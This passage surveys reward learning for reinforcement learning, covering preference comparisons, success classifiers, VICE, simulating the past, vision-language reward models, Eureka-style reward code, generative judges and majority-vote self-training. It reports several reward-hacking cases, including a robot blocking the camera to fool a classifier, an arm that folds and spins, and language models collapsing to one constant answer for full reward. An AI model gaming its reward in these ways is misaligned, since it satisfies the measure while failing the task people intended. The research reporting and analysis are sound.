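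Collecting clips can be dangerous, such as when a half-trained policy controls a patient's insulin. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) avoid this by asking about invented attempts. First, two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and write a short list of measurable features as code. For pandemic rules, the list might include the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The method then invents attempts by drawing a total for each feature from a plausible range. It considers pairs that differ in at most two features, asks which attempt is preferred in the pair with the most uncertain answer, and uses the answers to fit a weight for each feature.

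In one test, a language model answered the questions from a written description of the goals. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then measured how closely the learned reward's ranking of 500 simulated trajectories matched a reference reward's ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For a diabetes task that put the patient's health first, their method scored 0.85, while asking a language model to write the whole reward from the same description scored 0.27. However, asking for the whole reward did better on one of the two traffic-control rewards.

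Their method also did well in most cases when a simulated judge based on the reference reward gave the answers. But they fitted that judge to the same 500 trajectories they used for the test, which may have inflated the results. No person has yet judged the invented attempts, some of which are physically impossible.

### Judges who make mistakes

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a judge picks the worse of two clips approaches zero as the reward gap between them grows. But real judges sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%. If a judge picks the worse clip when the reward gap is 10, the ordinary loss is 10, and training shrinks the gap to reduce it. With the adjustment, the loss is about 3.

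This doesn't help if the mistakes follow some other pattern. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, uses the Bradley-Terry model without assuming that anyone knows how the judge errs, and acknowledges that the resulting estimates of what the judge wants can be poor.

For language models that act as judges, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest the opposite approach of treating every answer as correct. Each answer becomes a constraint that the preferred attempt must have the higher reward, and a standard optimisation program searches for weights that satisfy all the constraints. The method needs no assumption about how choice probabilities depend on reward gaps, but a single contradictory answer can make the constraints impossible to satisfy.

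Disagreement between judges is harder to handle than random error. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from a crowd, none of the five methods predicted the answers well. They attribute this to differences in people's preferences, and note that they designed their own method for a single judge.

### Combining kinds of feedback

Comparisons and ratings leave different things uncertain, so using both should help. The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give each. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, avoid setting these weights by hand. They write down how likely each piece of feedback would be under a given reward, then multiply the probabilities together. Comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model. For ratings, the probability of grade k is

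P(grade k) = F(ψₖ − R) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − R),

where R is the attempt's return, ψₖ₋₁ and ψₖ are the learned boundaries of the grade, and F(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Stops, where a supervisor halts the agent, become more likely as its mistakes accumulate. The method can also use demonstrations.

The table shows results without demonstrations. A score of 100 matches a near-optimal policy trained on the true reward, and 0 matches random behaviour.

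| Environment | Comparisons | Ratings | Stops | Comparisons and ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 91.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 82.3 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 90.0 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 84.3 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 47.5 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 73.3 |

Combining comparisons and ratings worked better than using either alone in four environments, but in Acrobot, adding comparisons to ratings made the result worse. The combination also used twice as much feedback as either kind alone. When Baur and colleagues held the total amount of feedback fixed, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind on the control tasks (the last three rows). On the grids, using only one informative kind was often better.

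They also corrupted one kind of feedback at a time in a model that used all four. On the two grids they highlight, the model kept at least 90% of its performance when the comparisons, ratings or stops were faulty, but only 38 to 50% when the demonstrations were faulty. This suggests that the model relied heavily on the demonstrations, so a system without an expert may not be as robust. All the feedback in these experiments was simulated.

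### When the reward follows the wrong feature

*Causal confusion* occurs when a reward model relies on a feature that merely accompanies what people prefer, such as keeping right when the vase always stood on the left. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of it in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward models on 52,326 simulated comparisons for each of three robot tasks, then used those models to train policies.

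| Task | Ranking accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most of the feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between their positions predicted the choices about as well as the distance did. But the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the learned reward was higher when the spoon moved towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching data, fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward, and the arm learned to fold up and spin. The learned rewards were higher for these behaviours than for those of a policy trained on the true reward, which means the problem was in the rewards, not the policy training.

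The large number of comparisons gave less protection than it seems to, because they were all the possible pairs among only 324 trajectories. Tien and colleagues looked for what made the problem better or worse:

- Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved reaching. It didn't help feeding, where the misleading feature came from the spoon's position, which the reward model needs.
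- Simulated errors in the judges' answers made policies much worse, while accuracy on new pairs stayed high.
- Hiding the food from the reward model cut feeding success from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food.
- More data and larger networks didn't solve the scratching task, but an extra input that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch improved results greatly.

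They also tried collecting new comparisons from the current policy over 50 rounds, but the problem remained. The experiment was preliminary, but it suggests that collecting new comparisons during training, which helped Christiano and colleagues in Pong, is not always enough.

### Asking judges for their reasons

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, ask judges to say why they prefer a clip. Their example is a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If every pair shows a large red box and a small blue one, the choices alone can't show whether size or colour matters, but the reason "because the box is larger" identifies size.

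Their method represents each trajectory as a list of numbers, φ, and uses a fixed language model to turn the reason into a direction, ψ. It then splits φ into a part along that direction and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

Both φ∥ and φ⊥ contribute to the reward, but training fits the Bradley-Terry model to the choices using only φ∥. The stricter of two versions also pushes the contribution of φ⊥ to be equal for both clips, so that colour information in φ⊥ can't explain the choice.

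The words alone don't show the network what size looks like, so it could still learn to map colour onto the direction for "larger". The experiments therefore used the same reason in tasks with opposite colours. The larger cube was always red when the robot had to pick it up and always blue when the robot had to place it, so only size matched the reason in both tasks.

Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours and tested the stricter version on new pairs. For picking, a reward model trained on that task alone ranked 54% of pairs correctly. Training on both tasks raised this to 60%, and adding reasons raised it to 82%. When the model worked from camera images, accuracy was 17% without reasons and 71% with them. The 17% was far below chance because the model followed the colour. Training on four tasks from images gave 53% without reasons and 96% with them.

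Judges may not need to explain every choice, since accuracy on picking was still 78% when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons. In the four-task experiment without images, however, reasons lowered accuracy on pulling from 91% to 86%.

All these tests ran in simulation, and a program wrote the reasons. In the colour experiments, the reasons were always true. People may name a feature that did not drive their choice, and training would then tie the reward to it.

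## Learning a reward from examples of success and from the state of the world

Comparisons and ratings require a person's time throughout the robot's training. For many tasks, it's quicker to show the result. For example, someone can put a cup on a shelf and photograph it, and a network can learn what the finished task looks like. A room where people already live also offers evidence of the results they want, and nobody has to prepare it.

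### Turning a classifier into a reward

A *success classifier* estimates the probability p that the task is finished from a state, usually a camera image. It learns from examples of success and failure. The robot's reward is then p or its logarithm. Singh, Yang and colleagues note in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) that the logarithm often rises smoothly as the robot nears the goal. With the logarithm, raising p from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the reward, as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1, so the robot gets some guidance long before it succeeds. Other systems use a cut-off. *PAKT* (2026) describes a separate classifier for each of four assembly tasks, with a reward of 1 when p exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise.

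This method can fail when the examples of failure cover too few situations. Suppose they all show an empty shelf. A classifier can label every training image correctly by checking for a cup in the part of the image where the shelf is. The robot can then get full reward by holding the cup between the camera and the shelf. Reinforcement learning is likely to find this mistake because it searches for any state with a high p, and nothing corrects the mistake if the classifier stays fixed. Preventing it in advance would require examples of failure from the whole range of states the robot could reach.

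### The policy's own states as failures

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) uses the policy's own states as the examples of failure. Its method, VICE, adapts adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) by replacing the expert's behaviour with examples of success. In each round of training, the policy acts, the classifier is trained to distinguish the policy's states from the examples of success, and the policy is then trained on the updated reward.

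Let p(success) be how often a state appears among the success examples, and p(policy) how often it appears in the policy's behaviour. The best possible classifier outputs

D = p(success) / (p(success) + p(policy)).

A state with a frequency of 0.2 among the examples and 0.05 under the policy gets D = 0.8. If the policy spends half its time holding the cup in front of the camera, a state with a frequency of only 0.001 among the examples, that state's D is 0.001/0.501, or about 0.002. VICE's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which is 1.4 for the first state and −6.2 for the second. The more often the policy exploits a state like this, the lower the reward for that state becomes.

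D no longer measures whether the task is finished. For a correctly shelved cup, D is only one third if the policy visits that state twice as often as the examples do. When the two sets of frequencies match, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0 everywhere, so a new policy could not learn from it. VICE therefore builds D, as AIRL does, from the policy's action probabilities and a separate learned function f. Even when D is 0.5 everywhere, f can still be higher for successful states, and Singh, Yang and colleagues use f alone as the reward.

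Fu and colleagues also let the designer choose whether to maximise the chance of success at every step, which suits balancing, or the chance of success at least once, which suits reaching a goal. If an attempt has two steps and an independent 50% chance of success at each, the chance of success at both is 25%, and the chance of success at least once is 75%.

The table shows the average final distance from the goal, over five runs, for agents that aimed for success at every step. The fixed classifier used states from a random policy as its examples of failure. The last column gives results for agents trained with a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 outside.

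| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move through a maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walk to a goal on four legs | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Push an object, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

VICE outperformed the true signal on the last two tasks, probably because its reward gives some guidance outside the goal region. The maze results vary too much between runs to distinguish VICE clearly from the fixed classifier.

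### Asking a person about the best-looking states

The original VICE needed millions of steps of experience, too many for most real robots. Singh, Yang and colleagues reduced this number in 2019 by reusing stored experience and, at regular intervals, asking a person whether the highest-scoring image since the last question showed success.

Singh, Yang and colleagues found that asking about the images the classifier was least sure of worked less well than asking about the images it scored highest. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, but it must not give high scores to failures, and those mistakes are all among the high-scoring images.

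They tested the method on a real robot arm, using only small camera images as input. For each task, the method started with 80 images of success and no demonstrations. The last four columns give success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Questions | Robot time | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
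| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book in an empty slot | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Ten trials is a small sample, and a policy with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all ten about one time in 18. But the fixed classifier's complete failure is hard to explain by chance. The bookshelf task also shows an advantage of using examples of success over a single goal image, because the shelf had several empty slots and the arm learned to choose between them based on where it started.

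### Skipping the reward

Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, train a policy from success examples without learning a reward first. Their network predicts whether an action will lead to success later. Write q(s, a) for the discounted probability of future success after action a in state s. It satisfies

q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · p(success | s) + γ · E[q(s′, a′)],

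where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a finished task stays finished. Then q is 1 in the finished state, 0.9 one step earlier and 0.81 two steps earlier, so the policy can improve by choosing actions with a higher q.

p(success | s) is unknown, so the method uses the success examples instead. The network is a classifier C, with q = C/(1 − C). Training moves C towards 1 on the examples, with a small weight, and towards γq′/(1 + γq′) on the robot's own experience, where q′ is the network's prediction of q for the next step. One step before the finished state, this second target is 0.9/1.9, or 0.47, which corresponds to a q of 0.9.

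This leaves one fewer network to tune. With 200 examples per task, the method outperformed approaches that learn a reward first, including VICE, on seven simulated manipulation tasks. It learned to pick an object from a bin and to hammer a nail, two tasks on which the other methods made no progress. However, it needs pictures of finished tasks, and it failed when Eysenbach and colleagues gave it full expert trajectories, which include many unfinished states.

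However, q depends on the policy and on how the robot moves, so it can't be reused on a changed robot the way a reward can. The network's predictions were also poorly calibrated, so a q of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance. Both this method and the competing methods failed on harder tasks from images.

Eysenbach and colleagues also identify an ambiguity that affects every method based on success examples. By Bayes' rule,

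p(success | s) = p(s | success) · p(success) / p(s),

where p(s) is how often the person who supplied the examples visited state s. Suppose eight photographs show a cup on a high shelf and two show one on a low shelf. If the person placed only those ten cups, both shelves always count as success. If the person placed 20 cups on the low shelf and rejected 18 of them, the low shelf counts only one time in ten. The photographs are identical in both cases.

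Earlier methods assumed, often implicitly, that the person visits states as often as the robot does. A robot that works mostly near the floor would then infer that people prefer high shelves, when people just find those shelves easier to reach. Eysenbach and colleagues propose a cautious alternative that assumes the least favourable visiting frequencies, so the policy has to reach many of the examples, including some difficult ones.

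### Simulating the past

Pictures of a shelved cup may leave out the vase altogether. Shah and colleagues get information about it from the room as the robot finds it. Their 2019 algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting there for T steps and has been roughly rational, as in maximum-entropy inference. It then works as follows:

1. Start with a guess at Alice's reward and compute how she would behave under it.
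2. Consider every past that could have ended in the observed state, and weight each by its probability under that behaviour.
3. Compare the features of those pasts, such as the number of broken vases, with what the guess predicts from the same starting point.
4. Raise the weights of features that are more common in the possible pasts than in the predictions, lower the others, and repeat.
5. Add the inferred reward to the one the designer wrote, and train the robot on the sum.

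Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times and the vase is intact. If she didn't care about the vase and walked through it half the time, the chance of it surviving is 0.5⁵, or 3%. If she walked round it 90% of the time, the chance is 59%. The vase is therefore about 19 times as likely to be intact if she usually avoids it.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds where the written reward left something out. They compared the algorithm with a penalty for any change and with *relative reachability*, a penalty for making other states harder to reach.

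| What the robot should do | Written reward alone | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase near Alice's route | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid a vase and a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Collect apples, with a written reward of zero | No | No | No | Yes |
| Put a battery in a train to keep it running | No | No | No | Yes |
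| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The two penalties can only discourage changes, while the algorithm can also infer a task. It inferred that Alice wanted apples in a basket because the basket had started empty and now held two. In the battery test, one of two batteries was missing and the train was still running. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, but also that she disliked batteries, because the two explanations fit almost equally well. The failure in the last row disappeared when the robot wasn't given Alice's starting position, because the inference then included routes on which she could have broken the vase.

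These tests make the problem easier by giving the algorithm an exact model of how the world responds to actions and a hand-written list of features, and by letting it work through every possible past. The algorithm also needs a value for T, the number of past steps to consider. If T is too small, it learns little. If T is too large, it still learns what to avoid, but if it assumes that someone took 100 steps to collect two apples, it infers that they are indifferent to apples. The inferred reward also tends to favour leaving things as they are, which can conflict with the robot's task, so someone has to choose how much weight to give each.

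Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, extended the idea to simulated robots, which have too many possible pasts to list. They trained networks to predict the previous action and state from the current state. The algorithm simulates backwards from the observed state, then forwards from the past state it reaches, and adjusts the reward so that the features of the two simulations match. Suppose the observed vase is intact but the current reward implies that Alice wants it broken. The backward simulation still contains an intact vase because it starts from the observed state. The forward simulation breaks the vase, and the algorithm uses the difference to correct the reward. A separate network learns the features beforehand, because one state contains too little information to train a whole reward network.

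The observed states came from policies that could already perform the behaviour, so the method still needed a competent agent to act first. It trained a simulated cheetah to balance on its front leg from a single observed state, though the balancing was somewhat erratic. It did less well at running backwards, scoring 5,730. A reward for resembling the observed state scored 12,443, close to the 13,361 of a policy trained on the true reward, so simulating the past may add nothing for a steady run. The full method did better than the simpler reward at balancing a pendulum, scoring 303 out of 1,000 against 6, with large variation between runs.

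Lindner and colleagues found the backward models hard to train and simulated at most ten steps in the balancing experiment. They also point out that a room may be messy because its owner is too busy to tidy it, and that most rooms reflect the choices of several people.

### Reward models for any robot task

A classifier trained to recognize shelved cups does not provide a useful reward for opening drawers. In 2025 and 2026, researchers increasingly fine-tuned vision-language models to score a video of any task against a written instruction. Two prominent examples, RoboReward and Robometer, both start from Alibaba's open Qwen3-VL models.

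| | RoboReward | Robometer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 45,072 scored examples, from demonstrations and from robot trials scored by people | Over a million recordings of people and 21 types of robot, including failed attempts |
| Artificial failures | Changed instructions and shortened videos | Mismatched instructions and rewound videos |
| Output | One score from 1 to 5 for a whole attempt | Progress and probability of success at each frame, and a preference when given two videos |

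Both projects had too few examples of failure. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failures from successful demonstrations by changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows only partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut videos off before the task was finished. A vision-language model checked the resulting labels, and people verified those in the test set. Without these artificial failures, the smaller RoboReward model's average error on the five-point scale rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

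*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) labels progress in expert videos by time, so the fourth of eight frames gets 0.5. Failed attempts can't be labeled this way, because the robot may advance and then drop the object. The model therefore also learns from pairs of videos, in which a success should rank above a failure at the same task and a normal video above a rewound one. These pairs need no new human judgments. The paper measures how well the final scores order failed, partial and successful attempts, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no relation. Training on progress labels alone gave 0.31, adding pairs raised this to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64.

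Someone with a new task now only has to write an instruction, but the models depend on demonstrations of many earlier tasks. Their rewards can already be used to train real robots. With RoboReward's larger model as the reward, an arm's success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% when a person gave the rewards. On a different task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 85%, while RoboReward raised it to 55%. RoboReward did worse partly because it often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object. Robometer has a similar weakness. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found that training with rewards from either model could increase both success and wrong-object failures.

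Newer models give more detailed output. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) describes one that also predicts the type of failure and whether the robot is recovering from it.

It's less clear how much the specialised training helps. *TOPReward* (2026) scores an attempt by the probability that a vision-language model with no reward training gives to the answer that the task is complete. On 279 attempts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 94 to 97% of the time, depending on the model's size, compared with 93% for Robometer. But in Liang and colleagues' test of ordering failed, partial and successful attempts, TOPReward scored only 0.13. A model without reward training may recognise finished tasks well but grade unsuccessful attempts poorly, and most of a robot's attempts early in training are unsuccessful.

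## Having a language model write or give the reward

RoboReward and Robometer learned from thousands of robot videos how to score attempts. A general language model already contains a lot of information about cups, vases and what people want done with them. Researchers use such models to produce rewards in three ways, which differ in how information about the intended task gets into the reward.

| What the model does | What the policy trains on | Where information about the task enters |
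|---|---|---|
| Writes reward code, then revises it after policies have trained on it | The number the code returns | The written instruction, the simulator's code, and the test that picks the best candidate |
| Judges each output | The judge's verdict | The principles or rubric in the prompt, and any human labels or critiques used to train the judge |
| Answers a question many times, or measures its own confidence | Agreement with the most common answer, or confidence | Only the question and the model's earlier training |

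### Writing the reward as code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, started from Singh and colleagues' optimal reward problem and used GPT-4 to search for the reward:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the states and actions.
2. It writes 16 reward functions in Python, each with named components such as distance to the target.
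3. A policy trains on each function, and a fitness function written by people scores the policies, for instance by whether the object reached its target.
4. GPT-4 receives the best function, along with a record of how its components and the fitness score changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.

Each search has five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so one task could take 400 training runs. The loop resembles the bilevel methods described earlier, except that the changes come from a language model instead of a gradient. The record of the components matters because a fitness score alone doesn't show which part of a reward failed. Removing the record lowered the average score on nine of the tasks by 28.6%.

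Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Its rewards did at least as well as the benchmark designers' rewards on 24 of the tasks. The designers' rewards had an advantage because the training settings had been tuned for them, but Eureka also had one because it chose its rewards using the same fitness function that determined the final scores. Some of its best rewards were negatively correlated with the designers', so the search did more than refine familiar formulas.

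GPT-4 might add a penalty for hitting a vase without being asked to, but, as with learned losses, the search doesn't favour keeping the penalty unless it raises the fitness score. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a fitness function may not match what people want. In one experiment, GPT-4 revised the reward using a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. Most of 20 people preferred the resulting gait to the one from Eureka's original reward, although the new gait was slower.

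Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent, published in 2026, uses feedback from videos. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks and writes rewards with one component for each. After policies have trained on these rewards, GPT-5 reviews videos of the policies, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains each score. It then revises the subtasks and the reward code, starting from the reward with the highest average score.

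The agent used this method to correct the humanoid that leaned its torso on a package. GPT-5 detected the weak hand contact and multiplied the reward for moving the package by the contact of whichever hand was touching it less, so the humanoid earned nothing for moving the package unless both hands touched it. The score for matching the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the benchmark's own reward.

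On 12 tabletop tasks, the Reward Design Agent and Eureka performed similarly, with average match scores of 0.95 and 0.87. On four humanoid tasks, the scores were 0.70 and 0.47, although Eureka's success rate was slightly higher. Eureka's humanoid sometimes threw the package to the target. GPT-4.1 assigned the match scores from videos, which favours the Reward Design Agent because it selects its rewards by a similar test. GPT-4.1 and the model used in that test may also overlook the same mistakes.

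The video analysis accounts for most of the improvement. In tests of individual components, adding it raised the match score from 0.35 to 0.82, and adding subtasks then raised the score to 0.84. The method requires a lot of training, because every candidate needs its own run. Using one candidate per round instead of eight lowered the match score from 0.84 to 0.46 and the success rate from 100% to 20%. The method also works less well when subtasks conflict. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it.

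An instruction that mentions the vase can lead to a subtask about it, which GPT-5 then checks in every video. Without that mention, the vase's safety depends on whether GPT-5 takes it into account.

### Judging outputs in words

Reward code works in a simulator, where variables record the position of every object. When the task is to write a moving story or a clear explanation, no variable measures success, so a language model can judge the output directly.

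The reward models in the section on comparisons turn a response into a single number. A *generative reward model* writes text. In its usual form, it works like this:

1. The policy produces two responses to the same prompt.
2. The judge reads the prompt and both responses, often with written principles or a rubric, which is a list of points to check.
3. It writes a critique and names the better response.
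4. The policy trains to make responses like the preferred one more likely.

A person can read the critique to see the reasons given for the verdict, although these may not be what determined it. The order of the responses can also affect the verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) therefore has the judge read each pair in both orders and drops the pair if the verdicts cancel out.

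Two kinds of judge were trained to evaluate creative writing. An answer-only judge outputs just "A" or "B" and learns by imitating labelled verdicts. A reasoning judge writes out its thinking first and learns by GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several outputs for one input and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The reward is 1 for a verdict that matches the label and 0 otherwise. For a judge with 4 billion parameters, GRPO raised agreement with the labels from 60.0% to 83.2%, while imitating a larger model's reasoning raised it only to 64.7%. Higher agreement doesn't guarantee a better reward, since policies trained with the answer-only judges were usually better than those trained with the reasoning judges.

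These judges learned from people only indirectly. Their labels came from a larger model that was trained on Reddit votes on stories and agreed with held-out votes 79% of the time. The smaller judges are likely to miss whatever the voters overlooked.

### Teaching the judge with human critiques

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix a weakness in rewarding only the verdict. With only two possible verdicts, a judge that guesses is right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever critique came with the correct guess. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right number.

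Human critiques could correct this, but they are expensive. Li and colleagues used 60,000 comparisons, of which only 12,000 had a critique written by a person. The other 48,000 had just a label for the better response. To use the critiques on all the data, they trained two helper models:

- A rubric generator lists the key points that a good critique of a particular pair should cover. It first learned from lists that another language model had extracted from the human critiques.
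- A checker marks each key point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique.

If m points are matched, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique's score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

With three points matched, one missing and one incorrect, q is 6/9, or 0.67. An incorrect point lowers q more than a missing one does. The judge's reward is 1 + λq for a right verdict, where λ sets how much the critique counts, and 0 for a wrong verdict, however thorough the critique.

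If all the sampled verdicts on a pair are wrong, they all get the same reward, which gives GRPO no learning signal. The judge then rewrites one of its critiques after seeing the rubric and the checker's marks, but not the correct verdict. If the rewrite reaches the right verdict, it replaces the original in training.

The rubric generator also keeps training on the 48,000 pairs without critiques, where it gets a higher reward when its rubrics score critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones. After training, the judge works without either helper.

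The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks for reward models.

| Starting model | Before training | Trained on verdicts alone | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62.9 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| Gemma3-12B | 63.1 | 67.4 | 70.3 |

Most of the gain depends on extending the critiques to the rest of the data. When Li and colleagues used the helpers only on the 12,000 pairs with critiques, the Gemma judge averaged 67.4, the same as with verdicts alone. When they stopped training the rubric generator early, the average was 66.7.

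The critiques also improved. With the full method, 17% of the Gemma judge's correct verdicts came with an unreliable critique, compared with 26% when the reward left out q. But the critiques still had little in common with human ones, scoring 19 out of 100 for overlap, up from 15 without q. GPT-5.5 made these assessments by comparing the judge's critiques with the human ones.

Li and colleagues also used the Gemma judges to train a small policy for 100 steps. Its score on an instruction-following test rose from 84.8 to 87.1 with the EnGRICH judge and fell to 83.7 with the judge trained on verdicts alone.

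Like the reasons in Hwang and colleagues' experiments, a critique can mention something that a label leaves out, such as a vase that the arm hit. If some critics noticed the vase, a rubric generator trained on their critiques may also include it in its rubrics for pairs that nobody has commented on.

### Rewarding the most common answer

The third procedure rewards responses that match the model's own most common answer, so it uses no labels, rubric or test. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to questions with short final answers. For each question, the model generates 64 responses. Those with the most common final answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The model trains on these rewards, then repeats the process with its updated parameters.

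Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same questions they tested it on, but without the answers. Its score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), replaces the vote with *self-certainty*, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from equal, averaged over the response. A response scores highly if the model strongly favoured a few tokens at each step.

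A small example shows what voting can and can't do. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise gives one common wrong answer. With three independent samples, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

If a model is right 60% of the time, a majority vote over three independent samples raises the label's accuracy to 64.8%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers the accuracy to 35.2%. With 25 samples, the accuracy rises to 84.6% in the first case and falls to 15.4% in the second. More samples make the label more consistent, but they push it towards whichever answer the model already gives most often. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this for questions with two possible answers in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They add that there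 is generally no way to tell a wrong majority from a right one without outside information.

Training on the vote then strengthens the preference. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that if training fully optimises the reward in one round, the majority answer's share p becomes

p′ = p·exp(1/β) / (p·exp(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the current policy. If exp(1/β) is 2, a share of 60% grows to 75%, then 86%, then 92%, whether the answer is right or wrong. Real updates move only part of the way each time, but in the same direction.

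### Why wrong votes can still help

In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, single answers from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B were more accurate than a 64-sample vote by the original model, although by this reasoning training could never do better than that vote.

Their explanation is that a wrong label still gives a correct reward of 0 to every wrong answer that doesn't match it. Early in training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. But the model started with an accuracy of 12.9%, so giving every response a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time, and the model would have learned nothing from it.

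Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, give a more convincing explanation. Each update combines the gradients from many questions, and they found that a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in its answers. The effect of a wrong label therefore depends on whether it pushes the model the same way as other wrong labels. A hundred equal pushes add up to a hundred times one push if they are in the same direction, but only about ten times if their directions are unrelated.

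On five small models, the errors from wrong votes were about as unrelated to each other as random noise, while the gradients from correct labels shared a direction. In one batch, the update based on votes was expected to improve the answers to 82% of the questions whose majority vote was wrong. Reversing up to 30% of the correct rewards at random didn't change the direction of the update, but reversing the same share by a rule that favoured short wrong answers over long correct ones ruined it. Voting should therefore work badly where a model has a misconception that affects many questions. Even in cases that favoured voting, training with correct labels produced a better final model.

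### How the training collapses

When the reward comes from a vote among a model's own answers, the model can get full reward by giving the same answer to every question. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports this happening in training on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on votes improved the model as fast as training on correct answers. After 400 to 600 steps, the reward jumped while accuracy on other tests began to fall. The model was producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

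*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from science questions in which a model calculated that a sucrose solution needed 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. The model also derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both responses earned full reward because all the other samples also ended in 0.

He and colleagues compared five rewards of this kind and tuned each one separately. Nearly all the settings eventually got worse, and even the most stable lasted only about 1,000 steps. The failures depended on the reward:

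- Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers the product.
- Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.
- Majority votes and self-certainty declined more slowly.

Self-certainty can rise while the answers get worse. In an example from *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), self-certainty rose from 93.7 at Intuitor's best checkpoint to 101.6 at the last one, where the answer was wrong despite repeated checking.

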